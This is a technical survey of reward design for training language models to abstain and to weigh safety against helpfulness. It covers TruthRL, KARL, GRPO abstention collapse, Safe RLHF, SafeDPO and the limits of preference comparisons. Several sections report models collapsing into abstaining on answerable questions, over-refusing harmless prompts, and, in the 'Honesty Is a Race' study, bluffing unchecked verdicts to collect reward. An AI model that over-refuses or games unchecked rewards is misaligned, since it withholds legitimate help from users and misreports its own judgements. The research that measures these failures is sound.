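In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the −1 and 0 rewards for abstaining. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

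In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward gives both −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. With eight answers, of which two are correct, three wrong and three abstentions, the binary reward gives the correct ones an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. With three labels, correct answers get +1.44, abstentions +0.16 and wrong answers −1.12. Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. (Wei and colleagues describe it as penalised in any group with a correct answer, which isn't quite right.)

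The table averages the four question sets. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Before training | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 0.0 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 |
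| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 14.9 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 2.0 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 47.8 / 14.6 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7 / 15.9 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 0.8 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 68.5 / 12.9 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention and produced the most correct answers. Adding the third label reduced wrong answers by 29 to 58 points and correct ones by 6 to 10 points. Only about 12% to 22% of the answers the models gave up would therefore have been correct, well below the break-even point of one half. Wei and colleagues' main measure is the correct rate minus the wrong rate, which is also what the three-label reward optimizes, so the measure favours that reward. A developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the binary reward.

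As with refusals, imitation training made the model abstain more broadly than reinforcement learning did. One baseline learned to imitate "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. It then abstained on 91.3% of grade-school math problems, compared with 2.7% for the model trained with the three-label reward.

### How much "I don't know" should earn

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows results in percent for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. A reward of −1 for abstaining corresponds to the binary reward. The break-even column gives the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

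| Reward for abstaining | Break-even p | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

Raising the reward from −1 to −0.5 reduced wrong answers by 12.6 points and correct answers by 2.6 points. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. The last three rows all have three labels, so the differences between them come from the value of the middle label.

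The quality of the grader mattered even more. When the researchers replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, the model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the rest wrong. The rules probably failed correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. If a grader accepts only half of the correct answers, a model that is right 80% of the time is scored as if it were right 40% of the time, and abstaining scores better. A strict guard model that fails careful answers encourages refusal in the same way.

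### The abstention trap

The same three labels worked less well in *KARL* (2026), where Gao, Huang and colleagues trained the same two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Llama's correct answers fell from 38.7% before training to 34.9%, and it abstained on 53.6% of questions. Qwen's correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83.0%. In a run with a small batch size, the model soon abstained on every question, so the reward saturated and learning stopped.

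Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common mixed groups that included abstentions. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in these groups, and lowering its reward doesn't help as long as a wrong answer earns even less. One abstention among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Abstaining may well be correct on those questions, but the model also starts abstaining on questions it could answer.

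Several methods keep the three outcomes and change how they affect the update. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes UCPO as giving zero advantage to any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. This removes the bias, but also the direct training on questions the model never gets right, where abstaining is most clearly appropriate.

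Other methods set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. *TIAR* (2026) uses 1 − 2p, where p is the model's success rate among its sampled answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − p for abstaining. It estimates p before abstention training and adds a correction if the model abstains too much or too little. Under both formulas, answering and abstaining still give the same average reward at a 50% success rate, but the model loses more reward by answering below that rate or abstaining above it. On a question the model gets right 90% of the time, abstaining gives 1.6 points less than answering on average under *TIAR*'s formula, compared with 0.8 less under the fixed three-label reward.

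### When the learning signal disappears

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty, which might be expected to pull a model back once it abstains too often. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, and v₀ the log-odds before training. With +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the pressure on v is

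P(1 − P) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no pressure to start again.

In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model can choose during training, and questions must share the mechanism that decides whether to answer. If each question had its own setting, the model would end up close to Chow's rule. With a shared mechanism, losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. The average reward rises towards zero throughout the collapse, so the training curve seems to show the model improving.

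Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In control runs that ignored the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

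Those runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's spread. GRPO does, which causes another problem once answers become rare. If one of a group's G responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. A developer might set λ to 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is at least 82% sure, but in these groups the break-even point is 50%.

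Their repair removes abstention from training. The model must always answer and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes an honest report the best one on average. Without the first term, a model that was right 30% of the time and reported 0.3 would score 0.79, while one that deliberately answered wrongly and reported 0 would score 1. An α above 1 prevents this. After training, the developer chooses a confidence threshold, below which the system replies "I don't know".

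With this reward, the share of questions the small model answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The outcome label here has only two values, and confidence is graded more finely. The researchers read confidence from the model's internal activations, so they haven't shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

*TruthRL* avoided the collapse, possibly because of its data. With its λ of 1, answering everything loses points only if fewer than half of the answers are right. Before training, Llama and Qwen were right on 53% and 56% of the CRAG questions they answered when given documents. In *KARL*'s tests on NaturalQuestions, the figures were 41% and 34%. But without documents, both models in *TruthRL* were also right on fewer than half of the CRAG questions they answered, yet neither stopped answering, so this can't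 be the whole explanation.

### Predicting when a model will bluff

A developer can estimate some of these outcomes before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies training that rewards one kind of verdict without checking it. In one task, a model decides whether a Python function has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the function fail, and it earns a reward of r only if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b with no check, so a true "correct" and a bluff about a buggy function get the same label.

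On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns r with probability p, for an average of pr, while the bluff always earns b. The model should therefore stay honest if pr/b is above 1. Chow's rule for abstention follows from the same comparison, except that the sure option there is "I don't know" and the failure is falsely claiming ignorance.

They tested this in seven conditions covering logic problems, code and mathematics, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. In six conditions, they found both a ratio at which runs collapsed and one at which runs survived. In four of these, 1 lay between the two ratios, and in the other two, runs survived at ratios slightly below 1. Some of these ranges are wide, and most of their endpoints come from a single run. For both code models, the range was 0.95 to 2.0.

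The mathematics test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. That gives a predicted threshold of λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Before training, the model abstained 2% of the time. The table shows how often it abstained after 100 steps.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|
| 0.25 × threshold | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 × threshold | 3% |
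| 1.25 × threshold | 6% |
| 4 × threshold | at least 99% (both runs) |

At four times the threshold, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times, it kept answering because its accuracy rose above the new break-even point of 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the model getting better at the honest option and giving it up.

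A direct test of the race compared the checked reward on logic problems with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four checked runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The lottery didn't reward valid attempts more than invalid ones, so it gave the model no training signal for improving.

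Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused problems, because training on buggy programs changed the models' verdicts on correct ones. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. This resembles how refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

### Which outcomes share a label

The number of labels explains little of the variation in these results. All the mathematics runs used three labels, yet abstention rates ranged from 1% to 99%. Which outcomes share a label may matter more, and some rewards with only two values do teach a model to abstain.

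Wei and colleagues tried a reward that counted "I don't know" as correct on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and as wrong on the rest. For Llama with retrieved documents, abstentions rose from 0.1% to 11.7% and wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 38.3%, while correct answers fell only from 52.2% to 50.0%. The simpler three-label reward, which gives "I don't know" its own label on every question, cut wrong answers much further, to 18.8%. The researchers suggest that the fixed list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

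*KARL* updates that judgment in every group. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any sampled answer is correct, and +1 if none is. Each group therefore has only two reward values. On NaturalQuestions, Llama ended with 42.7% correct answers, 40.6% abstentions and 16.7% wrong answers, which was more correct answers than with three fixed labels but also more wrong ones. *KARL* beat the fixed labels on the correct rate minus the wrong rate in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets.

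The reward alone doesn't explain that gain. Using it from the start gave 36.0% correct and 14.0% wrong, close to the 34.9% and 11.5% from fixed labels. The full method begins with a stage in which half the questions have an ordinary binary reward, so that the model practises answering before it learns when to abstain. When all the questions in that stage had the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned how, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

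A safety reward could use the same rule for refusals, marking them as failures when another answer in the group is both safe and helpful, and as successes otherwise. But the guard model's mistakes would then affect the refusals' scores too. If it labeled one dangerous answer safe, every correct refusal in that group would count as a failure.

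## How does the rule for combining scores change the result?

A developer who has a safety score and a helpfulness score must still choose a rule for combining them. That rule determines how much a safety failure counts against helpfulness and how far a mistake by the safety judge pushes the model towards refusing. In one experiment, two models trained with the same binary safety labels refused 0.4% and 12.4% of harmless prompts, though little differed between them except how training used the labels.

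### Five rules

The table gives the common rules for combining a helpfulness score h with a safety score s, both from 0 to 1. The last column describes what happens if s can only be 0 or 1.

| Rule | Formula | With a binary safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | h + w × s | Failing costs w points |
| Product | h × s | h if the answer passes, otherwise 0 |
| Threshold gate | h if s is at least t, otherwise 0 | h if the answer passes, otherwise 0 |
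| Minimum | the lower of h and s | h if the answer passes, otherwise 0 |
| Constraint | highest average h with average harm at most ε | At most a share ε of answers may fail |

With a binary safety label, the product, the gate and the minimum are the same rule, and an unsafe answer can never score higher than a safe one. Under a weighted sum, an unsafe answer scores higher if its helpfulness exceeds the safe answer's by more than the safety weight w.

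The three rules give different results once the safety score is graded. The table shows these results for the invented answers to the firework question, using the same graded safety scores as before.

| Answer | h | s | Sum, w = 1 | Product | Gate, t = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full and unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: detailed, minor lapse | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
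| C: safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

C ranks first under the sum and under the product, the rule OpenAI uses for safe completions. B ranks first under the gate and the minimum. The gate turns the graded score back into a binary one, and its threshold of 0.5 is low enough for B to pass. Under the minimum, C's safety advantage over B doesn't count because C's helpfulness score is lower than its safety score. A finer label therefore doesn't guarantee that the safer answer ranks first.

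### When the safety label is wrong

Suppose the guard model wrongly marks C unsafe with probability q and always passes the refusal, D. What follows is an illustrative calculation with the same invented scores, not a published result. Under h + w × s, the average rewards are

C: 0.6 + w(1 − q)  D: 0.1 + w

so refusing wins when q is above 0.5/w. That is 50% if w is 1 and only 5% if w is 10. Under h × s, C earns 0.6(1 − q) on average and D earns 0.1, so refusing wins only when q is above 83%. A developer who raises the safety weight to prevent harm also makes the model much more sensitive to false alarms.

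GRPO brings these thresholds closer together because it divides by the spread of each group's rewards. The last column of the table assumes groups of eight, with four answers like C and four refusals.

| Rule | Refusal wins on average reward | Refusal wins on average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, w = 1 | above 50% | above 50% |
| Sum, w = 10 | above 5% | above about 26% |
| Product | above 83% | above about 70% |

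With a weight of 10, one false alarm greatly increases the spread of scores in its group, so dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty. In groups without a false alarm, dividing by the spread enlarges C's half-point lead in helpfulness.

A graded label can again do worse than a binary one. If the judge always gives C a score of 0.94 instead of 1, refusing scores higher than C in every group at a weight of 10. GRPO would still favour C under a binary label that fails it 6% of the time. Over-refusal depends on the size of the penalty and the errors in the label as well as the number of levels.

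### Llama 2's switch

Meta used a form of gate for its Llama 2 chat models. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*, the company trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and used only one of the two scores for each answer:

reward = s if the prompt is tagged as risky or s is below 0.15, and h otherwise

Meta then converted this reward to log-odds and rescaled it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The rescaling made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

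The lenient threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The rule had to rely on prompt tags to catch the other unsafe answers.

For a dual-use request, whether the prompt is tagged as risky affects the result more than how finely safety is scored. If the firework question were tagged as risky, C and D would both earn 1.0, and the reward would not favor the useful answer. Without the tag, B would earn 0.8 and come first. The rule can also rank an unsafe answer just below the safety threshold above a safe refusal. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10 earns 0.10.

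Touvron and colleagues varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples, but didn't compare the switch with another rule. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples throughout. More safety data made the model much safer and left its average helpfulness score unchanged, but increased false refusals. With all the safety data, the model falsely refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". An average helpfulness score can therefore hide over-refusal if few of the test prompts look risky.

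### A weight that adjusts itself

A fixed weight has to suit the whole of training, although the model's failure rate changes along the way. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a limit. A reward model R scores helpfulness and a cost model C scores harm, both trained largely on human comparisons. A cost above zero means unsafe, and a cost below zero means safe. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, using the combined objective

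(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

The multiplier λ acts as the weight on safety. After each step, training updates it by

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the model meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness takes over.

The adaptive multiplier still produces a weighted sum at any moment, so Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still less well than the adaptive multiplier when GPT-4 judged both qualities. The comparison covered one round of training on one model, Alpaca-7B.

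After three rounds of training, human reviewers classed 2.45% of the model's answers as harmful, down from 53.08% before, and also found the model more helpful. Each round added new prompts and new labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal.

Their cost models correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe, an error rate of 4.4% to 15.5%. In the example above, with a weight of 10, false alarms on 5% of careful answers were enough to make refusing score higher than answering. But the error rate also includes harmful answers misclassified as safe, so the rate of false alarms on careful answers could be higher or lower.

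### What an average limit permits

A limit on the average of a binary cost caps how often a model gives unsafe answers, regardless of how dangerous those answers are. If an unsafe answer has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of 0, an average cost of 0.1 means that one answer in ten is unsafe.

Suppose a policy can choose any mix of the four firework answers, as long as the average cost is at most 0.1. With the strict binary label, A and B both cost 1, so the most helpful mix is C nine times in ten and the fully unsafe A once in ten. With a graded cost of 1 − s, B costs only 0.3, and the best mix is C two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Unsafe answers become more than three times as common, but the policy never gives the full instructions.

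A limit on a graded cost therefore caps total harm, and the policy can reach the same total through many small lapses or a few severe ones. Costs in Safe RLHF can also be negative, so an answer that is safer than necessary can offset a dangerous one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

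The same thing happened in training. After Safe RLHF, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an average cost of −6.92, well within the limit, but 23% of its answers still had a cost above zero.

Peng and colleagues replace the cost C with the higher of C and 0. All safe answers then count the same, as they do with a binary label, and only unsafe answers differ in cost. The share of unsafe answers from the Llama model fell to under 9%. Its helpfulness score rose by 0.16 over the starting model, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 1.20. Their method also never lets the penalty weight fall and trains safe answers on helpfulness alone, so the change in the cost may not explain the whole difference. They didn't test for over-refusal.

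Other methods keep the graded cost but change the type of limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the model satisfies the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

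### Limits on harm and refusal together

A developer can also limit refusals directly, but a limit makes label errors more damaging. If a guard model wrongly flags 8% of careful answers and the limit on flagged answers is 5%, a model whose answers are all careful would still have to refuse 37.5% of the time to comply. The same error would cause no refusals under a weighted sum with a weight of 1.

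*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested limits of 10% each on harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, using a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text. An open 4-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each answer was harmful and the probability that it was a refusal. If these probabilities are calibrated, their average equals the true rate, so a limit on the average also limits how often harm occurs, even though each score is a probability rather than a yes-or-no label.

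The refusal scores were poorly calibrated. They averaged 0.18 on harmless training prompts, while an independent judge counted only 2% of the answers as refusals. Because the scores were 0.16 too high, a 10% limit on the score amounted to a −6% limit on real refusals, which no model can meet. So the penalty for refusing kept rising even though the model hardly ever refused harmless requests. Han used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the scores in the penalties and limits, but left them unchanged in the base reward. The table shows the average of three runs, in percent.

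| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The correction made the model safer, but over-refusal also rose from about one to four of the 100 harmless test prompts, too small a sample for a precise comparison. On a pooled set of 400 prompts, over-refusal stayed at or below 2%.

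The correction created some ties but never reversed which of two answers scored higher. A constraint therefore needs meaningful score values, not just the right order. Han confirmed this with another scorer by cubing its probabilities, which lowers them all but keeps their order. With the cubed probabilities, the harm limit seemed satisfied from early on, its multiplier returned to zero, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% using the original probabilities.

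Standard GRPO can also cancel the multiplier, because it cancels any weight when only one score varies within a group. On harmful prompts, only the probability of harm varies. In three runs with standard GRPO, λ rose above 3 while the harm rate ended at 10.2%, no better than without limits. The runs in the table avoid this by normalising each objective before applying the multiplier, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes.

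Fixed weights did not transfer well between scorers. A harm penalty of 2 worked about as well as a harm limit with one scorer (8.1% harmful answers against 7.6%), but not with the open model (9.7% against 7.1% with corrected scores). Tightening the harm limit from 20% to 10% and then 5% reduced harmful answers from 12.0% to 7.6% and then 6.5%, while over-refusal stayed at 2–3%. These were single runs, and the 5% run had not reached its limit when training ended.

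### Choosing the score by the type of prompt

Another option is to avoid combining the scores and let the type of prompt determine which one applies. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses this rule in TARS:

reward = f × (safety score on harmful prompts, or helpfulness score on harmless ones)

where f is 1 if the model formats its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 minus the highest harm score from an automatic moderation system, except that any answer with a harm score below 0.1 gets the full 1. That makes part of a graded scale binary on purpose, to leave the model more freedom to explore.

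A bare refusal of a harmful prompt still gets the full score. When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon saturated, and the model stopped reasoning at length and began refusing harmless requests too. The full method counteracts this by including harmless prompts, where a refusal gets a low score.

The researchers also tried a single reward model for general preferences on both types of prompt. Models trained with it had a similar tradeoff between resisting attacks and answering harmless XSTest prompts to those trained with separate rewards. Separate rewards allowed a wider range of tradeoffs, so a developer could get a safer but less helpful model by changing the mix of prompts. In this experiment, the rule mainly affected which tradeoffs were available. Reasoning seems to have mattered more, since models trained on the same rewards without reasoning had a clearly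 worse tradeoff.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, from October 2026, also uses safety alone on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, its reward is

the lower of s and (s + u + o)/3

where u is usefulness and o is honesty, all on continuous scales. A perfectly safe refusal with low usefulness gets only the average, so it can't earn full marks through safety. An answer that is less safe than its average gets its safety score. Without the honesty term, this rule would give the four firework answers 0, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.55. The safe partial answer comes first, ahead of B, which a plain minimum would put first. With a binary safety label, the rule becomes a gate on the average.

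The full method, Beacon, reduced over-refusal on XSTest to 0.4% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 25.6% after ordinary GRPO. Harmful answers fell from 12.4% to 3.1% on WildJailbreak but rose from 18.8% to 20.9% on HarmBench. Beacon also trains the model to imitate safe reference answers and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

In a test of the separate parts on Qwen3-8B, over-refusal was 1.2% with everything included, 7.8% without the prompt-specific rewards, and 6.6% without the penalty for drifting on harmless prompts, so the penalty contributed almost as much as the rewards. The researchers didn't test the minimum by itself. The safety results are also hard to interpret because one version has an average error of 2.36% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, which is impossible if over-refusal is one of the four rates in the average, as it is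 in the main results.

### Safety before helpfulness

The strictest rule places every safe answer above every unsafe one and uses helpfulness only to rank the safe ones. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it with nothing more than helpfulness comparisons and a binary safety label for each answer. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a reward model. Before training, SafeDPO edits the pairs:

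- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

An optional margin widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers.

Kim and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that uses the same labels to drop every pair whose more helpful answer is unsafe. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same dataset. The table gives XSTest results, in percent, for both and for two methods that also use comparisons of harm.

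| Training | Over-refusal | Harmless answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO, pairs with unsafe winners dropped | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness alone | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

Swapping pairs instead of dropping them eliminated harmful answers and raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 12.4%. The safety label had the same number of levels in both cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict rule, since a limit on average cost allows some risky answers. But SafeDPO was also much safer than Safe RLHF on this benchmark, so its higher over-refusal may partly reflect the usual tradeoff between safety and over-refusal. Kim and colleagues did not compare a version with graded safety labels.

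Five human reviewers rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost equally on 100 questions from the training dataset's test set. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. Most of the questions were unsafe, so the comparison could easily have missed over-refusal.

SafeDPO counts each pair as one comparison in practice, so correct labels can outweigh a false alarm, even though in theory the method gives unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity. If the training data repeatedly paired C with D, SafeDPO without the margin would favour the refusal only if more than half of the labels for C were wrong. With a very large margin, it would favour the refusal even if only a third were wrong.

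## Can comparisons between answers set a tradeoff, or are ratings needed?

When a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt, the label doesn't record how much better it is. A developer who has only such comparisons can't work out how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous answer. To set that tradeoff, the developer needs something else, such as ratings, safe-or-unsafe labels or a weight they choose themselves. In theory, even a little of this extra information helps a lot, but in practice its value is limited by how consistently judges grade, which is often not very consistently.

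### What a comparison leaves out

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a judge prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the judge prefers it is 73%, and a gap of 3 raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If judges preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best fit is a gap of about 1.

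Only the gap appears in the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result. Comparisons therefore don't set a zero point for the reward. Judges ranking the firework answers by safety would place B (detailed, with one lapse) above A (full and unsafe) and below C (the safe partial answer), whether or not they considered B acceptable.

The size of the gap depends only on how often judges choose each answer, so it can misrepresent how much better one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health advice to dangerously wrong advice. The formula gives both improvements the same large gap. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from similar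 pairs.

### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from such comparisons can always find the best model. The proof needs just two prompts. Suppose a model can't tell a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it, so training can only make it refuse both or answer both. Two developers agree about which response is better in each case, but not about how much it matters:

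| | Dangerous request | Harmless look-alike | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Refusal | Answer | |
| Value to developer 1 | 10 | 1 | Refuses both |
| Value to developer 2 | 1 | 3 | Answers both |

(The values are invented.) Both developers would produce the same comparisons, with one win for refusing and one for answering. An algorithm that sees only these comparisons must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, even if the judges make no mistakes.

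The theorem assumes a single developer with consistent preferences over whole models, so the problem isn't disagreement between judges. It also assumes the model can't improve on one prompt without getting worse on another. If the model could treat the two prompts separately, the developer could train it to give the winning response to each. But Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread between similar prompts, so a developer can't count on the model treating them separately.

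This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't mean that comparisons usually select the wrong model. It also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A judge could instead choose between two improvements, such as removing a dangerous answer to one prompt and removing a needless refusal of another. That choice is still a comparison, but it provides some of the missing information about how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

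To show that training makes such tradeoffs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may come from noisy labels or failures to generalise, so the figure doesn't show how many tradeoffs were unavoidable or whether they were bad.

### A good answer that never comes first

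*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. It treats training as a choice of which existing strategy a model should apply to which prompts, and compares this to an election in which the prompts vote for strategies. Earlier research had found that standard training on comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

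The next table adapts their example to safety, with invented values. The model can't tell the three prompts apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. On each prompt, the best strategy earns two points and the second-best earns one.

| Strategy | Harmless prompt 1 | Harmless prompt 2 | Dangerous prompt | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
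| Careful partial answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

The careful answer has the highest total value, but it doesn't rank first on any prompt, so the full answer gets the most points. If a full answer to the dangerous prompt had a value of −100 instead of 0, the ranking on each prompt would stay the same, so the full answer would still get the most points.

Zhao and colleagues call a strategy like the careful answer a compromise candidate. They prove that learning from comparisons can do badly even with unlimited comparisons and perfect judges. For any model with m strategies and far more prompts than it can tell apart, there is some goal on which the best achievable model is better than the one learned from comparisons by a factor of at least order √m.

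They expect this to matter more for reasoning than for safety training. In reasoning, the compromise is often to double-check a solution, which is useful overall but unnecessary on many individual problems. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human judge to compare pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, and in most cases it chose the answer that didn't backtrack. A careful partial answer to a dual-use request could also lose such comparisons, but they didn't test that.

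Judges' inconsistency can sometimes reveal how much better one answer is than another, which a single comparison cannot. If judges split more evenly when two answers are closer in value, exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the difference in value can be calculated from how often each answer wins. Zhao and colleagues doubt that this is reliable for developers, who would have to know how inconsistency relates to value. If the probability that A wins is instead r_A / (r_A + r_B), the worst-case loss returns and can grow in proportion to m.

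A small number of ratings would limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which the loss stays within a constant factor however large m, the number of strategies, becomes, while the number of ratings required grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. They suggest that the ratings could simply flag especially poor answers. A pass-or-fail safety label does this, so even a coarse label can supply information that a large set of comparisons lacks.

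### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal data by having five annotators go through more than 25,000 pairs of answers and state how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, although no money changed hands. Unlike ratings out of 5, dollar amounts can be compared as multiples, so an improvement priced at $5 is worth five times as much as one priced at $1. The annotators estimated that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

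After rescaling, one pair of answers to a question about data structures had a value of 6.34, and the worse answer was just the text "#NAME?". Another pair had a value of 0.13 because both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was only slightly more formal and informative.

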